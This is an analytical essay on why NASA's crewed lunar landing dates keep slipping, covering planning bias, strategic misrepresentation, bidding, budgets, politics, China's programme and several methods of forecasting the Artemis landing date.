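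To test whether the students were trying to impress the researchers, Buehler and colleagues told some participants in a second study that their forecasts would be checked, but this made no difference. On average, participants were 74 percent sure they would finish their academic work on time, but they did so in 37 percent of cases.

In a third study, students thought aloud while they made their forecasts. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about plans for the work, and only 3 percent were about possible problems. They also tended to blame their earlier delays on outside events that were unlikely to recur. In 2021, NASA's leaders similarly blamed a lawsuit, the pandemic and Congress for the delay of the 2024 landing. Each of these did cause delay, but planners who treat every delay as a one-off have no reason to allow time for future delays.

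Buehler and colleagues studied thesis students, but they also cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. *Backward planning* reports that later researchers found the same bias in many kinds of personal and professional work.

If the planning fallacy explains early lander dates, outsiders should forecast better than the people doing the work, and they usually have. Auditors expected later dates than NASA did for the landing planned for 2024, and NASA's analysts expected later dates than Boeing and SpaceX did for the crew capsules. But the fallacy cannot explain why, in 2024, NASA publicly aimed for September 2026 when it had already done a more cautious calculation and was formally committed to February 2028.

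### A culture of optimism

*NASA's Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (2012), a report by the agency's inspector general, found a similar "culture of optimism" at every level of NASA. Auditors interviewed 85 people, including current and former administrators, project managers and outside experts. They traced the optimism to Apollo, which led the agency to believe it could overcome any technical problem.

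Every project manager the auditors asked considered their project a success, whether or not it had kept to its budget and schedule. The auditors also read the plans for seven projects, and all seven defined success in technical terms, with no measure of cost or schedule.

Many interviewees spoke of "Hubble Psychology", the expectation that a late project will get more money and that good science will make people forget the delay. In 1977 NASA estimated that the Hubble Space Telescope would cost $200 million and be ready in 1983. It took two years longer and cost about $1.2 billion. Astronauts also had to correct a flaw in its mirror after launch, but most people now regard the telescope as a triumph.

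The Curiosity Mars rover is a clearer example of how optimism affects a schedule. Its senior managers had just landed two smaller rovers. Independent assessors recommended a cost reserve of 50 to 70 percent, but the project kept 30 percent. The rover missed its 2009 launch window, and the two-year wait for the next one added $900 million to its cost.

Interviews show what people believe about their own agency, and managers have an obvious interest in blaming someone else. Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees named unstable funding as one of the biggest problems. But a 2009 NASA review of 13 earlier studies of its cost growth, dating back to 1973, also supports the finding about optimism. The studies listed optimistic estimates and unworkable initial schedules as causes in every decade.

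The auditors wanted NASA's senior leaders to question the estimates that optimistic people produced. They did not want the agency to lose its optimism, because few people would attempt such projects without it.

### Strategic misrepresentation

Some forecasters give figures they know are too low so that a project will be approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies very large projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation.

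Flyvbjerg's best-known evidence concerns costs, not dates. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects. The average overrun was 28 percent, ranging from 20 percent for roads to 45 percent for rail.

The researchers inferred the cause by eliminating other explanations:

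1. If the errors were honest technical mistakes, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates. They were much rarer.
2. If forecasters were inexperienced or had poor methods, their estimates should have improved. They had not improved in 70 years.
3. If forecasters were sincerely too optimistic, a whole profession should have learned from its failures by now.
4. Low estimates help promoters win approval, and the penalties for being wrong are small. Deliberate underestimation therefore fits the data best.

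Flyvbjerg and colleagues also relied on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American transport planners admitted they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But the researchers did not claim to have conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

The first step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because honest estimates can also produce an early date. In the earlier example of four lander tests, they added up to a date eight months before the average. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the lack of improvement. One possibility is that governments choose from many proposals and tend to approve those that look cheapest, so the approved projects include a large share of the underestimates.

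Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, rejected the choice between error and lying as a false dichotomy. They wrote that "no evidence at all" supported delusion and deception as the main explanations (TransportXtra, *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*). They would measure overruns from the budget at contract signing, a later baseline that gives a smaller figure. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, also argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport projects came from flawed methods.

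Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging a contractor, but finding out whether officials were well informed when they approved a project requires the estimate they had at the time. Likewise, an auditor assessing SpaceX's performance on its lander can start from the 2028 baseline, but someone who wants to know whether Congress had a realistic date in 2019 has to start from 2024.

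In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause, but he has since given psychology a larger role. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that political bias dominates in big, prominent projects but that cognitive bias is probably present too. This is more plausible, because a manager under pressure to produce an early date can easily come to believe in it.

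NASA's then administrator, Michael Griffin, said in 2008 that supporters of individual missions had played down technical difficulty or grossly underestimated costs to get the missions started. He said everyone knew that a mission was almost impossible to cancel once it had begun, so the aim was to start it "no matter what has to be said or done". He was describing missions in general, and no comparable admission exists for the lander dates.

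Among the lander dates, the 2024 goal is the strongest case for misrepresentation, because NASA kept using it to ask for money after an analysis it had requested pointed to mid-2026. But SpaceX's own study had found 2024 possible, and NASA's leaders may have believed the company could beat the later date.

### The most optimistic bidder

Competition can produce an early date even when every bidder is honest. Suppose a lander will take 72 months. Each company estimates the schedule independently, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 12 months. If the agency chooses the shortest schedule, that schedule's expected error depends on how many companies bid.

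| Number of bidders | Average winning schedule, in months | Average delay, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 58.0 | 14.0 |

If a contract goes to the bidder who promises the earliest date, the winner is probably one who underestimated how long the work will take. Economists call this the winner's curse. Adding bidders makes the winning date earlier without making anyone work faster. NASA also considers price and technical quality, so the effect on its schedules should be smaller.

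Companies also have reasons to give optimistic estimates. In its summary of Flyvbjerg's work, *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes vendors who deliberately underestimate costs to sell a project. Some of NASA's interviewees in 2012 complained about understated contractor proposals. The agency's project handbook uses the term "buy-in" for an overly optimistic estimate that helps a project get started.

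A fixed price makes lateness expensive for the company, but it does not stop bidders from offering early dates. A bidder that underestimates how long the work will take also underestimates how much the delay will cost, so it offers a low price along with an early date. Boeing and Masten did bear the cost of their mistakes, but only after NASA had planned around their dates.

Bidding best explains the early dates for the robotic landers, because NASA chose among companies that had never landed on the Moon and had little experience to correct their estimates. It explains the first crewed lander's date less well, because NASA had already asked for a landing in 2024 and the companies were not competing to name the date. A company that privately expected 2027 had little reason to say so. Apollo's 1967 target was also set before Grumman had its contract.

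### What it costs to admit a delay

Congress usually funds NASA one year at a time, and often late. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General, NASA received its annual appropriation by the start of the fiscal year only seven times between 1959 and 2012. In the other years, it usually had to work under temporary funding at the previous year's level and could not start new projects.

A development project's spending should rise quickly in its early years, so a funding shortfall then is a serious problem. NASA had planned to give a rainfall satellite $443 million between 2005 and 2008 but provided only $172 million. Its launch date moved from June 2010 to June 2013. Managers who are short of money tend to put off difficult work, and on the James Webb Space Telescope deferred work cost two to three times the original estimate.

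A shortage of money explains why a landing date slips, but it explains why the date was too early only if planners should have known that the money would not come. Altair's planners should have known, because their schedule depended on a budget that Congress had never approved. Apollo missed its 1967 target even though its funding stayed near its peak, and NASA's robotic landers were late mainly for reasons other than missing appropriations.

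Budgets also discourage managers from giving later dates. In 2009 NASA capped the cost of a small X-ray telescope at $105 million. Its managers later said they could finish it for $135 million, but independent estimators put the cost at $150 million and predicted a delay. NASA cancelled the project in May 2012. The auditors praised the decision, and it probably saved money. But another manager could conclude that it is safer to give a realistic estimate after most of the money has been spent.

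Curiosity's managers had a similar worry about appearances, telling reviewers that a reserve above 50 percent would look like a vote of no confidence in the project. An official who asks for two more years on a lander may likewise seem to be admitting failure, even if that is an ordinary allowance for problems.

### Presidential terms and rivals

The 2024 goal would have fallen at the end of Trump's second term if he had won reelection in 2020. The current goal, 2028, falls in the last full year of the second term he won in 2024. The timing of the current goal may be partly a coincidence, because NASA had already planned for 2028 before the White House changed the date in 2019.

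Other presidents chose dates they could not have met in office. George W. Bush's deadline of 2020 came almost 12 years after his last day as president. A distant date also has a political advantage, because a successor will have to explain any delay. Self-interest could therefore explain either a near date or a distant one, which makes the theory hard to test.

A better reason to want a landing within one presidency is that new presidents change the programme. NASA went from the Shuttle to Constellation to SLS in six years, and cancelled the Altair lunar lander in the process. A schedule that puts the landing ten years away may be more realistic, but the agency is less likely to carry it out.

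Rivalry with another country also pushes dates earlier. A congressman suggested 1967 for the Apollo landing because of Soviet plans, and Isaacman presents 2028 as part of a race with China. A rival's schedule can show how much a government wants to land by a certain year, but not how long a lander takes to build.

### The case for an early date

The best defence of an early date is that it changes how people work, which was Webb's reason for Apollo's tight internal target. Elon Musk similarly argued at TED in 2022 that a company should set the most aggressive internal timeline it can because work expands to fill the time available.

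The effect can be large. In the earlier example, each of the four lander tests lasts between 2 and 10 months, with an average of 5. Suppose the team uses any spare time for improvements, so it never hands over its work early. If the manager allows 5 months per test, a quick test still takes 5 months and a slow one takes longer. The average rises to 5.74 months, or 23 months for all four tests. If the manager allows only 3 months per test, hardly any test finishes with time to spare, and the average total is 20.2 months.

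The tighter schedule therefore saves almost three months, even though the teams will almost certainly miss its 12-month total. A manager could reasonably use it inside the project, but 12 months would be a very poor forecast to give Congress or the team making the spacesuits.

Buehler and colleagues found some evidence that deadlines affect when people finish. In their second study, students with an external deadline had an average of 12.9 days to finish an assignment, predicted they would need 5.9 and took 11.0. Their finishing times closely followed the deadlines, though this may partly be because teachers allowed more time for longer assignments. About 81 percent met the deadline somebody else enforced, but only 39 percent met their own earlier forecast, which supports firm deadlines more than optimistic targets.

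An early date can also help engineers find problems sooner. SpaceX learned about its fuel leaks by flying Starships. Otherwise, it might have spent years analysing a design with the same faults. This approach works when a company can accept losing prototypes. It worked badly for Curiosity, which entered full development before several key technologies were ready, so engineers had to rebuild its propulsion system and repeat tests on other parts of the spacecraft.

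Webb got most of the benefit of an early date without relying on it publicly. The drawback is that the teams know about the later date and may treat it as the real one. That is a fair reason to keep some reserve under headquarters' control, but it does not justify withholding the odds of meeting the schedule from the people who pay for the programme.

### Schedule pressure and safety

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's leaders had been determined to launch the space station module Node 2 by 19 February 2004. That commitment influenced many decisions in the months before the accident. The board thought it may also have affected how managers dealt with foam that had come off during an earlier flight.

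Every pause to investigate the foam would have threatened the schedule, so managers had a reason to prefer to see it as a maintenance problem. The date did not cause the foam to break away, and NASA had been flying with this problem for years.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire, raised concerns that Commercial Crew managers could feel pressure to accept risks to get the capsules flying, because the programme was late and NASA depended on seats on Russian spacecraft.

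An early target date is fairly safe while engineers can respond to a problem by moving it, but it becomes dangerous when the date is fixed and they have to remove a test instead. In 2019, for example, NASA responded to the 2024 deadline by dropping every uncrewed demonstration of the lander, although it later restored one.

Isaacman is right that more time does not automatically make a crew safer, but rewarding managers for punctuality also has risks. In 2011 the Aerospace Corporation drafted a proposal for NASA to offer such rewards, but the two organisations could not agree on it because of concerns that the incentives might harm the missions.

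### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union, like NASA, set an early landing date. On 3 August 1964 its leadership ordered a crewed lunar landing in 1967 or 1968. That allowed less than four and a half years, over two years less than Grumman needed. The Soviet N1 rocket first flew in February 1969, after the deadline had passed. All four of its test flights failed, and no cosmonaut landed on the Moon.

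The Soviet case counts against any explanation based only on American elections and budgets. Soviet leaders did not face presidential terms or annual votes in Congress, but they had a rival, and their design bureaus competed for support much as companies do.

In October 2026, China still aimed to land astronauts on the Moon "before 2030", according to Fan and Li (2026), in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*. Wang Xiang, chief designer of its lunar programme, described the mission at a symposium that month. One rocket will send the Lanyue lander to lunar orbit, and a second will send three astronauts in the Mengzhou capsule, two of whom will go down to the surface. The landing will take two launches, compared with about 16 in SpaceX's 2021 plan.

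Wall (2026) reports in *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'* that a leaked slide gave the sequence of missions.

| Year | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Mengzhou flies in Earth orbit without a crew |
| 2028 | Lanyue lands on the Moon without a crew and takes off again |
| 2029 | Both spacecraft rehearse the full mission without a crew |
| Before the end of 2030 | First crewed landing |

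The slide's deadline is up to a year later than the official one. To land before 2030 begins, China has to fit the rehearsal and the crewed mission into 2029, with four launches of a large rocket that is not due to fly until 2028. Officials could switch from one phrase to the other without many people noticing the delay.

Either version includes more testing than NASA's current plan. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) quotes Wang on two principles: test lunar operations near Earth where possible, and try to fly every crewed mission without people first. China plans two uncrewed landings that include the return from the surface. NASA requires one uncrewed landing from each company, and SpaceX's lander does not have to return to lunar orbit in its test.

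People's Daily's *From Earth orbit to deep space* (2026) reports that China has completed escape tests of Mengzhou, landing and takeoff tests of Lanyue, and engine firings and a low-altitude flight of the Long March 10 rocket. A related rocket, the Long March 10B, reached orbit on its first flight in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026), officials said on 24 November that joint exercises with the next rocket and Mengzhou were still to come, followed by a test flight. They said Lanyue's first flight was on schedule.

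These sources are mostly state media, and China has no equivalent of GAO that publishes the programme's internal dates. Delays do become public when a launch is close. China postponed Chang'e-7 in August 2026, less than two weeks after a rare launch failure, according to CNA's *China says unmanned moon mission delayed over 'launch conditions'* (2026). In October, People's Daily listed it as a mission for the following year without mentioning the postponement. Outsiders can therefore see that China has kept its public landing date, but not how much of its reserve it has used to do so.

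## What past records say about forecasting a landing date

Outsiders can see how often NASA's landing date has moved, but not how much reserve the agency has left. For each announcement, the table shows the number of months until the landing date that NASA or the White House gave.

| Announced | Landing date given | Months to go |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | End of 2024 | 69 |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest | 38 to 49 |
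| January 2024 | September 2026 | 32 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 | 30 |
| December 2025 | 2028 | 25 to 36 |
| February 2026 | Early 2028 | About 25 |
| October 2026 | Early 2028, or by the end of 2028 | About 17, or 26 |

Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257* (2026) describes the December 2025 executive order as formally moving the landing from 2027 to 2028, after Starship's failures had made the lander the slowest part of the programme. The last row has two dates because Creech's slides put the first landing in early 2028, while Aviation Week gave the goal as the end of that year. The calculations below use March and December 2028 for these dates. Payload's *NASA pushes crewed moon landing to Artemis IV* reported that a second attempt would follow about ten months after the first, though Isaacman was not committed to flying both in 2028.

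In January 2024 NASA was 32 months away from its landing date. Almost two years later, it was still 25 to 36 months away.

Analysts can use such records to forecast a landing date in several ways. Apart from the figures credited to GAO, the arithmetic below is illustrative, and small changes to the inputs can move the result by years.

### Comparing the lander with finished projects

Reference class forecasting starts from how long similar projects took, rather than from the steps that remain in the new one. The forecaster chooses a set of finished projects, looks at the spread of their durations and decides where the new project belongs in it. The method is meant to counter the planning fallacy, because past durations include time lost to problems nobody had planned for.

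In November 2023, GAO made a simple comparison of the lander's schedule with those of 29 NASA spaceflight projects that had launched between 2010 and 2022 and cost more than $250 million each. Those projects had taken 92 months on average from project start to launch. NASA was allowing the lander 79 months, from May 2019 to December 2025. At the average pace, the landing would come in early 2027.

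NASA's target has since moved past that average. March 2028 is 106 months after the project started, and December 2028 is 115 months after. By November 2026 the project was 90 months old, so the lander should be compared only with projects that took longer than that. An average that includes projects finished in 60 or 70 months is no longer much use.

If project durations follow a normal curve with a mean of 92 months and a standard deviation of 30, projects that last more than 90 months take about 115 months on average. That would give a date of December 2028 for the lander. The date would be April 2028 with a standard deviation of 20 months, and August 2029 with a standard deviation of 40.

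These dates are probably too early, because most of the 29 projects were robotic. A probe's development is essentially over when it launches, but a crewed lander first has to fly to the Moon without a crew, and engineers then need time to study the results. It may be fairer to compare the 92 months with the launch of the uncrewed lander, which SpaceX plans by the end of 2027, in month 103. Adding to that date the 14 months that SpaceX originally allowed between the uncrewed and crewed flights gives February 2029, while adding the two years that NASA programmes have usually needed gives December 2029.

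GAO's average for projects launched since 2010 also rose, from almost 87 months in 2021 to about 92 in 2023. A project counts toward this average only after it launches, so the slowest projects are added last. If 25 of the 29 projects in the 2023 average were already in the 2021 one, for example, the other four must have averaged about 123 months.

Crewed vehicles are a better comparison, but there are very few of them. The table applies their durations to SpaceX's lander, counting from the company's selection in April 2021.

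| Vehicle | Months from contract | Lander date at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's crew capsule, to certification | 74 | June 2027 |
| Apollo's lunar module, to first landing | 80 | December 2027 |
| Average in the Inspector General's 2021 audit | 102 | October 2029 |
| Boeing's crew capsule, not yet certified | At least 146 | June 2033 or later |

NASA no longer plans a landing as early as the first two dates. The third date depends on the starting point used. Counting from the May 2020 design contracts instead would give November 2028.

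### Working forward from a design review

A project's early milestones also indicate how long the whole project will take. The lander's preliminary design review came after 42 months. If that was 35 percent of the way through the schedule, which is the average, the project would take 120 months in total and the landing would be in May 2029.

An estimate based on the next milestone, Key Decision Point C, is later. GAO found that NASA's major projects reach this milestone after 39.1 percent of their schedule on average. The lander reached it in December 2023, after 55 months. At the average pace, its full schedule would take about 141 months (55 ÷ 0.391) and end in early 2031.

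The results differ by almost two years because the lander took 13 months to get between the two milestones, while a typical 92-month project takes about four months. The first Starship launch failed during those 13 months, and NASA put the lander's schedule under review. 2029 is the better estimate if that was a one-off setback, but the later date deserves more weight if it was a sign of how hard the work is.

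The percentage also varies a lot around the average. If the lander reached its preliminary design review after 30 percent of its eventual schedule, it would finish in January 2031. At 45 percent, it would finish in February 2027, which is no longer achievable.

Dividing the elapsed time by an average percentage also tends to give too early a date. Suppose the only two past projects passed the review at 25 and 45 percent of their schedules, and a new project reaches it after 42 months. Dividing 42 months by the average of 35 percent gives a total of 120 months. But the new project would take 168 months if it resembled the first project and 93 if it resembled the second, an average of 131.

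The lander looks less unusual now that its schedule is longer. In 2023 it had used 53 percent of its planned time to reach the preliminary design review. If the landing takes place in December 2028, that share will be 37 percent, close to the average. By this measure NASA's later target is reasonable, although the date of Key Decision Point C is a reason to doubt it.

### How fast the landing date has moved

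Another approach is to measure how much the target slips each month and assume it will keep slipping at the same rate.

The target landing date slipped 39 months, from the end of 2024 to March 2028, over the 91 months from March 2019 to October 2026. That is 0.43 months of slip per month, so each month of work brought the landing only 0.57 months closer. In October 2026 the target was 17 months away. At the same rate, the landing would take about 30 months (17 / 0.57) and come in April 2029.

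If NASA's real target is December 2028, the slip is 48 months and the slip rate is 0.53. At that rate, the remaining 26 months of schedule would take about 55 months (26 / 0.47), putting the landing in May 2031. Moving the target nine months later moves the forecast 25 months later because it increases both the time left and the slip rate.

The starting point matters even more.

| Measured from | Target at that time | Forecast from March 2028 target | Forecast from December 2028 target |
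|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019, before Pence's speech | 2028 | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| March 2019 | December 2024 | April 2029 | May 2031 |
| November 2021 | December 2025 | May 2029 | May 2032 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 | November 2029 | September 2038 |
| December 2024 | June 2027 | March 2029 | September 2038 |

The first row assumes no slip, because NASA was aiming for 2028 before the White House changed the date. The forecasts for 2038 come from short periods in which the target date slipped by almost a year for every year that passed. They aren't credible, but they follow from the same formula as the others.

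The method has erred in both directions on earlier spacecraft. In December 1966, Apollo's managers expected a landing no earlier than the second half of 1969, about 19 months later than the target set in 1961. From that slip rate of 0.28, the method would have forecast a landing in July 1970, a year too late. For SpaceX's crew capsule, the same calculation in January 2018 would have forecast certification in September 2019, 14 months too early.

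Slip rates usually change as a project matures. Apollo's fell to almost nothing in its last year, when the rocket, the main spacecraft and the lander all existed. But the launch tower NASA was building for the larger version of SLS kept slipping. According to GAO, the contractor was originally supposed to finish the tower's final evaluations by February 2023. By February 2026, NASA expected delivery between March and July 2027, a slip of more than 0.6 months per month over almost seven years. NASA then stopped the work. An outsider could not have told from the slip rate alone which project was about to recover.

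### Does NASA meet its 70 percent dates?

NASA estimated a 70 percent chance that the lander would meet its February 2028 baseline date. If such estimates are accurate, at least seven in ten projects should meet their baseline dates.

Four of NASA's major projects completed development during GAO's 2026 assessment, which allows a small check.

| Project | Result against original baseline date |
|---|---|
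| Probe of the solar system's edge (IMAP) | 3 months early |
| Radar satellite built with India (NISAR) | 34 months late |
| Orion capsule | 3 years late |
| Quiet supersonic aircraft | 45 months late |

Only one of the four projects met its date. If each had a 70 percent chance of doing so and their delays were independent, the chance that at most one would succeed was 0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³, or about 8 percent. This is a reason to doubt the 70 percent figure, but it is far from proof that the figure was wrong. All three late projects were in development during the pandemic, so their delays were probably not independent. NASA can also approve a baseline below 70 percent, which would make a miss less surprising.

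NASA missed its revised dates too. The radar satellite launched nine months after its second baseline date, and the aircraft flew a year after its own.

An older Congressional Budget Office study of 72 programmes also implied that Constellation needed twice its planned reserves for 65 percent confidence.

A forecaster could combine the official 70 percent figure with the record by treating the figure as if it came from ten earlier projects, seven of which met their dates. Adding the four recent projects, one of which met its date, gives 8 out of 14, or 57 percent. The choice of ten is arbitrary, and a forecaster who trusts NASA's models less would use a smaller number. Using four earlier projects instead of ten gives 48 percent.

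That estimate is for a typical project on the day NASA sets its baseline. Three years later, SpaceX no longer had the time it needed between the propellant transfer and February 2028, so the lander is now much less likely to meet that date.

### How well have the auditors done?

Nobody can fully score the auditors' estimates until the landing takes place. The table shows the smallest error, in months, that each estimate could have if NASA lands a crew at the end of 2028. All of these errors would grow if the landing came later.

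| Estimate | NASA's target at the time | Estimated date | NASA's error | Estimate's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Corporation, February 2020 | December 2024 | Mid-2026 | 48 | 30 |
| GAO's average project, May 2021 | December 2024 | August 2026 | 48 | 28 |
| Inspector General's longest delay, November 2021 | 2025 | May 2028 | At least 36 | 7 |
| GAO's average project, November 2023 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 36 | 23 |

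All four estimates were more accurate than NASA's target but still too early. The three other than the Inspector General's predicted only about two-fifths of the delay. In November 2023, for example, GAO pointed to a landing 13 months after NASA's date, but the delay will be at least 36 months if the crew lands in December 2028.

The comparison is slightly unfair to GAO, which showed what would happen at an average pace but did not predict that the lander would achieve it. GAO's firm conclusion in 2023 that a 2025 landing was unlikely was correct. The Inspector General's March 2026 finding that SpaceX's lander would not be ready by June 2027 also looks likely to prove correct, since NASA no longer plans a landing that year.

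Similarly, NASA's 2018 risk analysis for the crew capsules predicted about half of SpaceX's delay. An outside estimate later than the official date is therefore usually worth believing, but more as the earliest likely date than as the middle of the likely range.

Apollo is the main exception. Disher and Tischler's 1963 forecast put the landing more than two years too late because Mueller then cut test flights. NASA's current managers have already simplified the mission and added a second company, so a forecaster should avoid counting some of those time savings twice.

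### What forecasters and bettors expected

People on forecasting sites estimate landing dates directly, and some markets let them bet on the result. The forecasts below were all made before Starship's first orbital flight in September 2026, so they do not show what forecasters think now.

By mid-2025, 97 people had answered Metaculus' *When will NASA next land astronauts on the Moon?* (2021). Their median forecast was 19 June 2029, two years after NASA's target at the time. They gave a 25 percent chance of a landing by 27 November 2027, a 75 percent chance of one by August 2031, and a 3.6 percent chance of one after December 2039.

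A landing before 2028 is no longer planned, so the earliest part of that forecast is obsolete. Linear interpolation between the published points puts about 27 percent of the forecast's probability before 2028. Removing that portion and scaling up the rest moves the median to August 2030 and leaves about a 22 percent chance of a landing during 2028. This adjustment ignores everything else that has happened since the forecast, including the decision to use either lander.

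Bettors were also sceptical of NASA's 2027 date. In early 2025, prices on Kalshi's *NASA lands on the moon?* market implied a 17 percent chance that a crewed NASA mission would land before 2028, and a 5 percent chance that one would land before 2027. Bettors had staked about $136,000, a small sum for a market open to the public.

In May 2026, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold put the chance that Artemis IV would launch by the end of 2028 at 13 percent. According to Mantic's copy of the question, it resolves to yes if "the Artemis IV SLS/Orion stack lifts off from the pad" by then, even if the mission later fails. The chance that the mission lands a crew by the same date must be lower.

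In November 2025, the 132 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China land the next person on the Moon?* collectively gave China a 50 percent chance. China officially aims to land people before 2030, so many of the forecasters must have expected a long American delay or only a short delay to China's landing.

The bettors have done well so far on the 2027 date, but a single event doesn't show that events they give a 17 percent chance happen 17 percent of the time. Forecasters also read the same audits and announcements as everyone else, so their agreement with GAO is weak additional evidence.

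### Why past records can mislead

Most of the calculations above put the landing between late 2028 and early 2031. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them use the same start date and delays. Starship's failures in 2025, for instance, pushed back NASA's target, raised the slip rate, and made forecasters more pessimistic.

Delays to different projects also share causes. GAO reports that NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of its workforce, and that the losses had affected 25 of its 36 major projects. If staff shortages slow the certification of one lander, they will probably slow the other too. A forecaster who counted those as two independent delays would be too confident about how often delays happen.

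Including unfinished projects in an average also makes NASA's delays look shorter. In GAO's latest assessment, the four projects that completed development finished 28 months late on average, while the other 14 had reported average delays of about four months. Some of those 14 had only recently set their baselines, NASA had paused or cancelled others, and GAO notes that new projects rarely report delays in their first year. The average across all 18 is about nine months, mainly because most of them have not yet had time to fall further behind.

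NASA can also change the mission. According to SpaceNews, Cathy Koerner played down reports in June 2024 that NASA was considering a test of Starship and Orion in Earth orbit. She said the agency was studying backup plans but had not changed the current one. Twenty months later, NASA adopted such a test as the new Artemis III. The recorded dates for "Artemis III" therefore refer to two different missions, and the first lander to carry a crew to the surface may now come from a company that GAO's original comparison did not include.

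Some critics reject the choice of reference class. Love and his colleagues argued that the size of an overrun in a transport project depends on the point from which it is measured, and the same problem arises here, where the starting point could be May 2019, May 2020 or April 2021. Another objection is that SpaceX should not be compared with government projects, because it builds vehicles faster and learns from losing them.

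NASA wanted SpaceX's crew capsule certified by the end of 2017, 39 months after the contract, but certification took 74 months, 90 percent longer than planned. The company's lunar lander was supposed to take 44 months, from April 2021 to December 2024. With the same overrun, it would take about 84 months, and the crew would land in April 2028. This is one of the more favourable forecasts for NASA, but it rests on one project, and the lander is much harder to build than the capsule. It also assumes that SpaceX can complete the propellant transfer, the uncrewed landing and certification in about a year and a half.

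These objections are reasons to use a wider range of dates and to change the forecast when new evidence arrives, but they don't make the planners' schedule more reliable.

### Events that should change the forecast

The propellant transfer between two Starships would be the most informative event for SpaceX's lander. SpaceX has at various times allowed 18 or 23 months between the transfer and the crewed mission. A landing in December 2028 would require the transfer by June 2027 under the shorter interval, or by January 2027 under the longer one.

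Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of a landing by the end of 2028. They think the chance that SpaceX will transfer propellant by June 2027 is 90 percent if NASA is going to meet that landing date, and 30 percent if it isn't. A transfer by June should raise the forecast to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43 percent. If there is no transfer by then, the forecast should fall to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.56), or about 3 percent. A forecaster with more confidence in Blue Origin would lower the forecast less.

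The uncrewed landing matters almost as much. SpaceX would have to complete it by about October 2027 to keep its original 14-month interval before a crewed landing in December 2028. A flight late in 2027 would not rule out a 2028 crewed landing, but NASA would have to study the results faster than SpaceX once planned.

Blue Origin's tests will give less warning of problems with its own propellant system. According to GAO, the company plans to test propellant transfer on the ground and then during its uncrewed demonstration mission, so a failure in space would come during the same flight that is meant to show that the lander can reach the surface. An earlier sign of schedule trouble could come from the company's critical design review, planned for December 2026. GAO reported in July that the review still required a large amount of work. New Glenn also has to fly again before much else can happen.

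NASA officials told GAO in June that they planned to fly a stand-in spacesuit on Blue Origin's lander during Artemis III and to demonstrate spacewalking in the new suits at the space station around the same time. The spacewalk would be better evidence of whether the suits are ready, because it would test whether an astronaut can work in them, while the stand-in can only record launch conditions.

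A firm launch date for Artemis III would also help because it would be easy to check, whereas the mission could slip several months within "mid-2027" without any announcement. If the mission slips past the end of September, NASA will probably get only one chance to land in 2028.

NASA's review of the lander's baseline should produce a new formal date. That date will be much more useful if NASA publishes the probability of meeting it and specifies which lander and tests it covers. A 2029 baseline would be only weak evidence against a landing in 2028, because baselines include schedule reserve. The current baseline, February 2028, was 17 months later than the target NASA held in 2024.

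Other news deserves little weight. Another official statement that 2028 remains the goal adds almost no information, since NASA repeated its earlier goals until shortly before dropping them. Completed payment milestones show that a company is working, but not that it will fly on time. However, a change of wording from "early 2028" to "2028" is easy to miss and could mean a delay of nine months.
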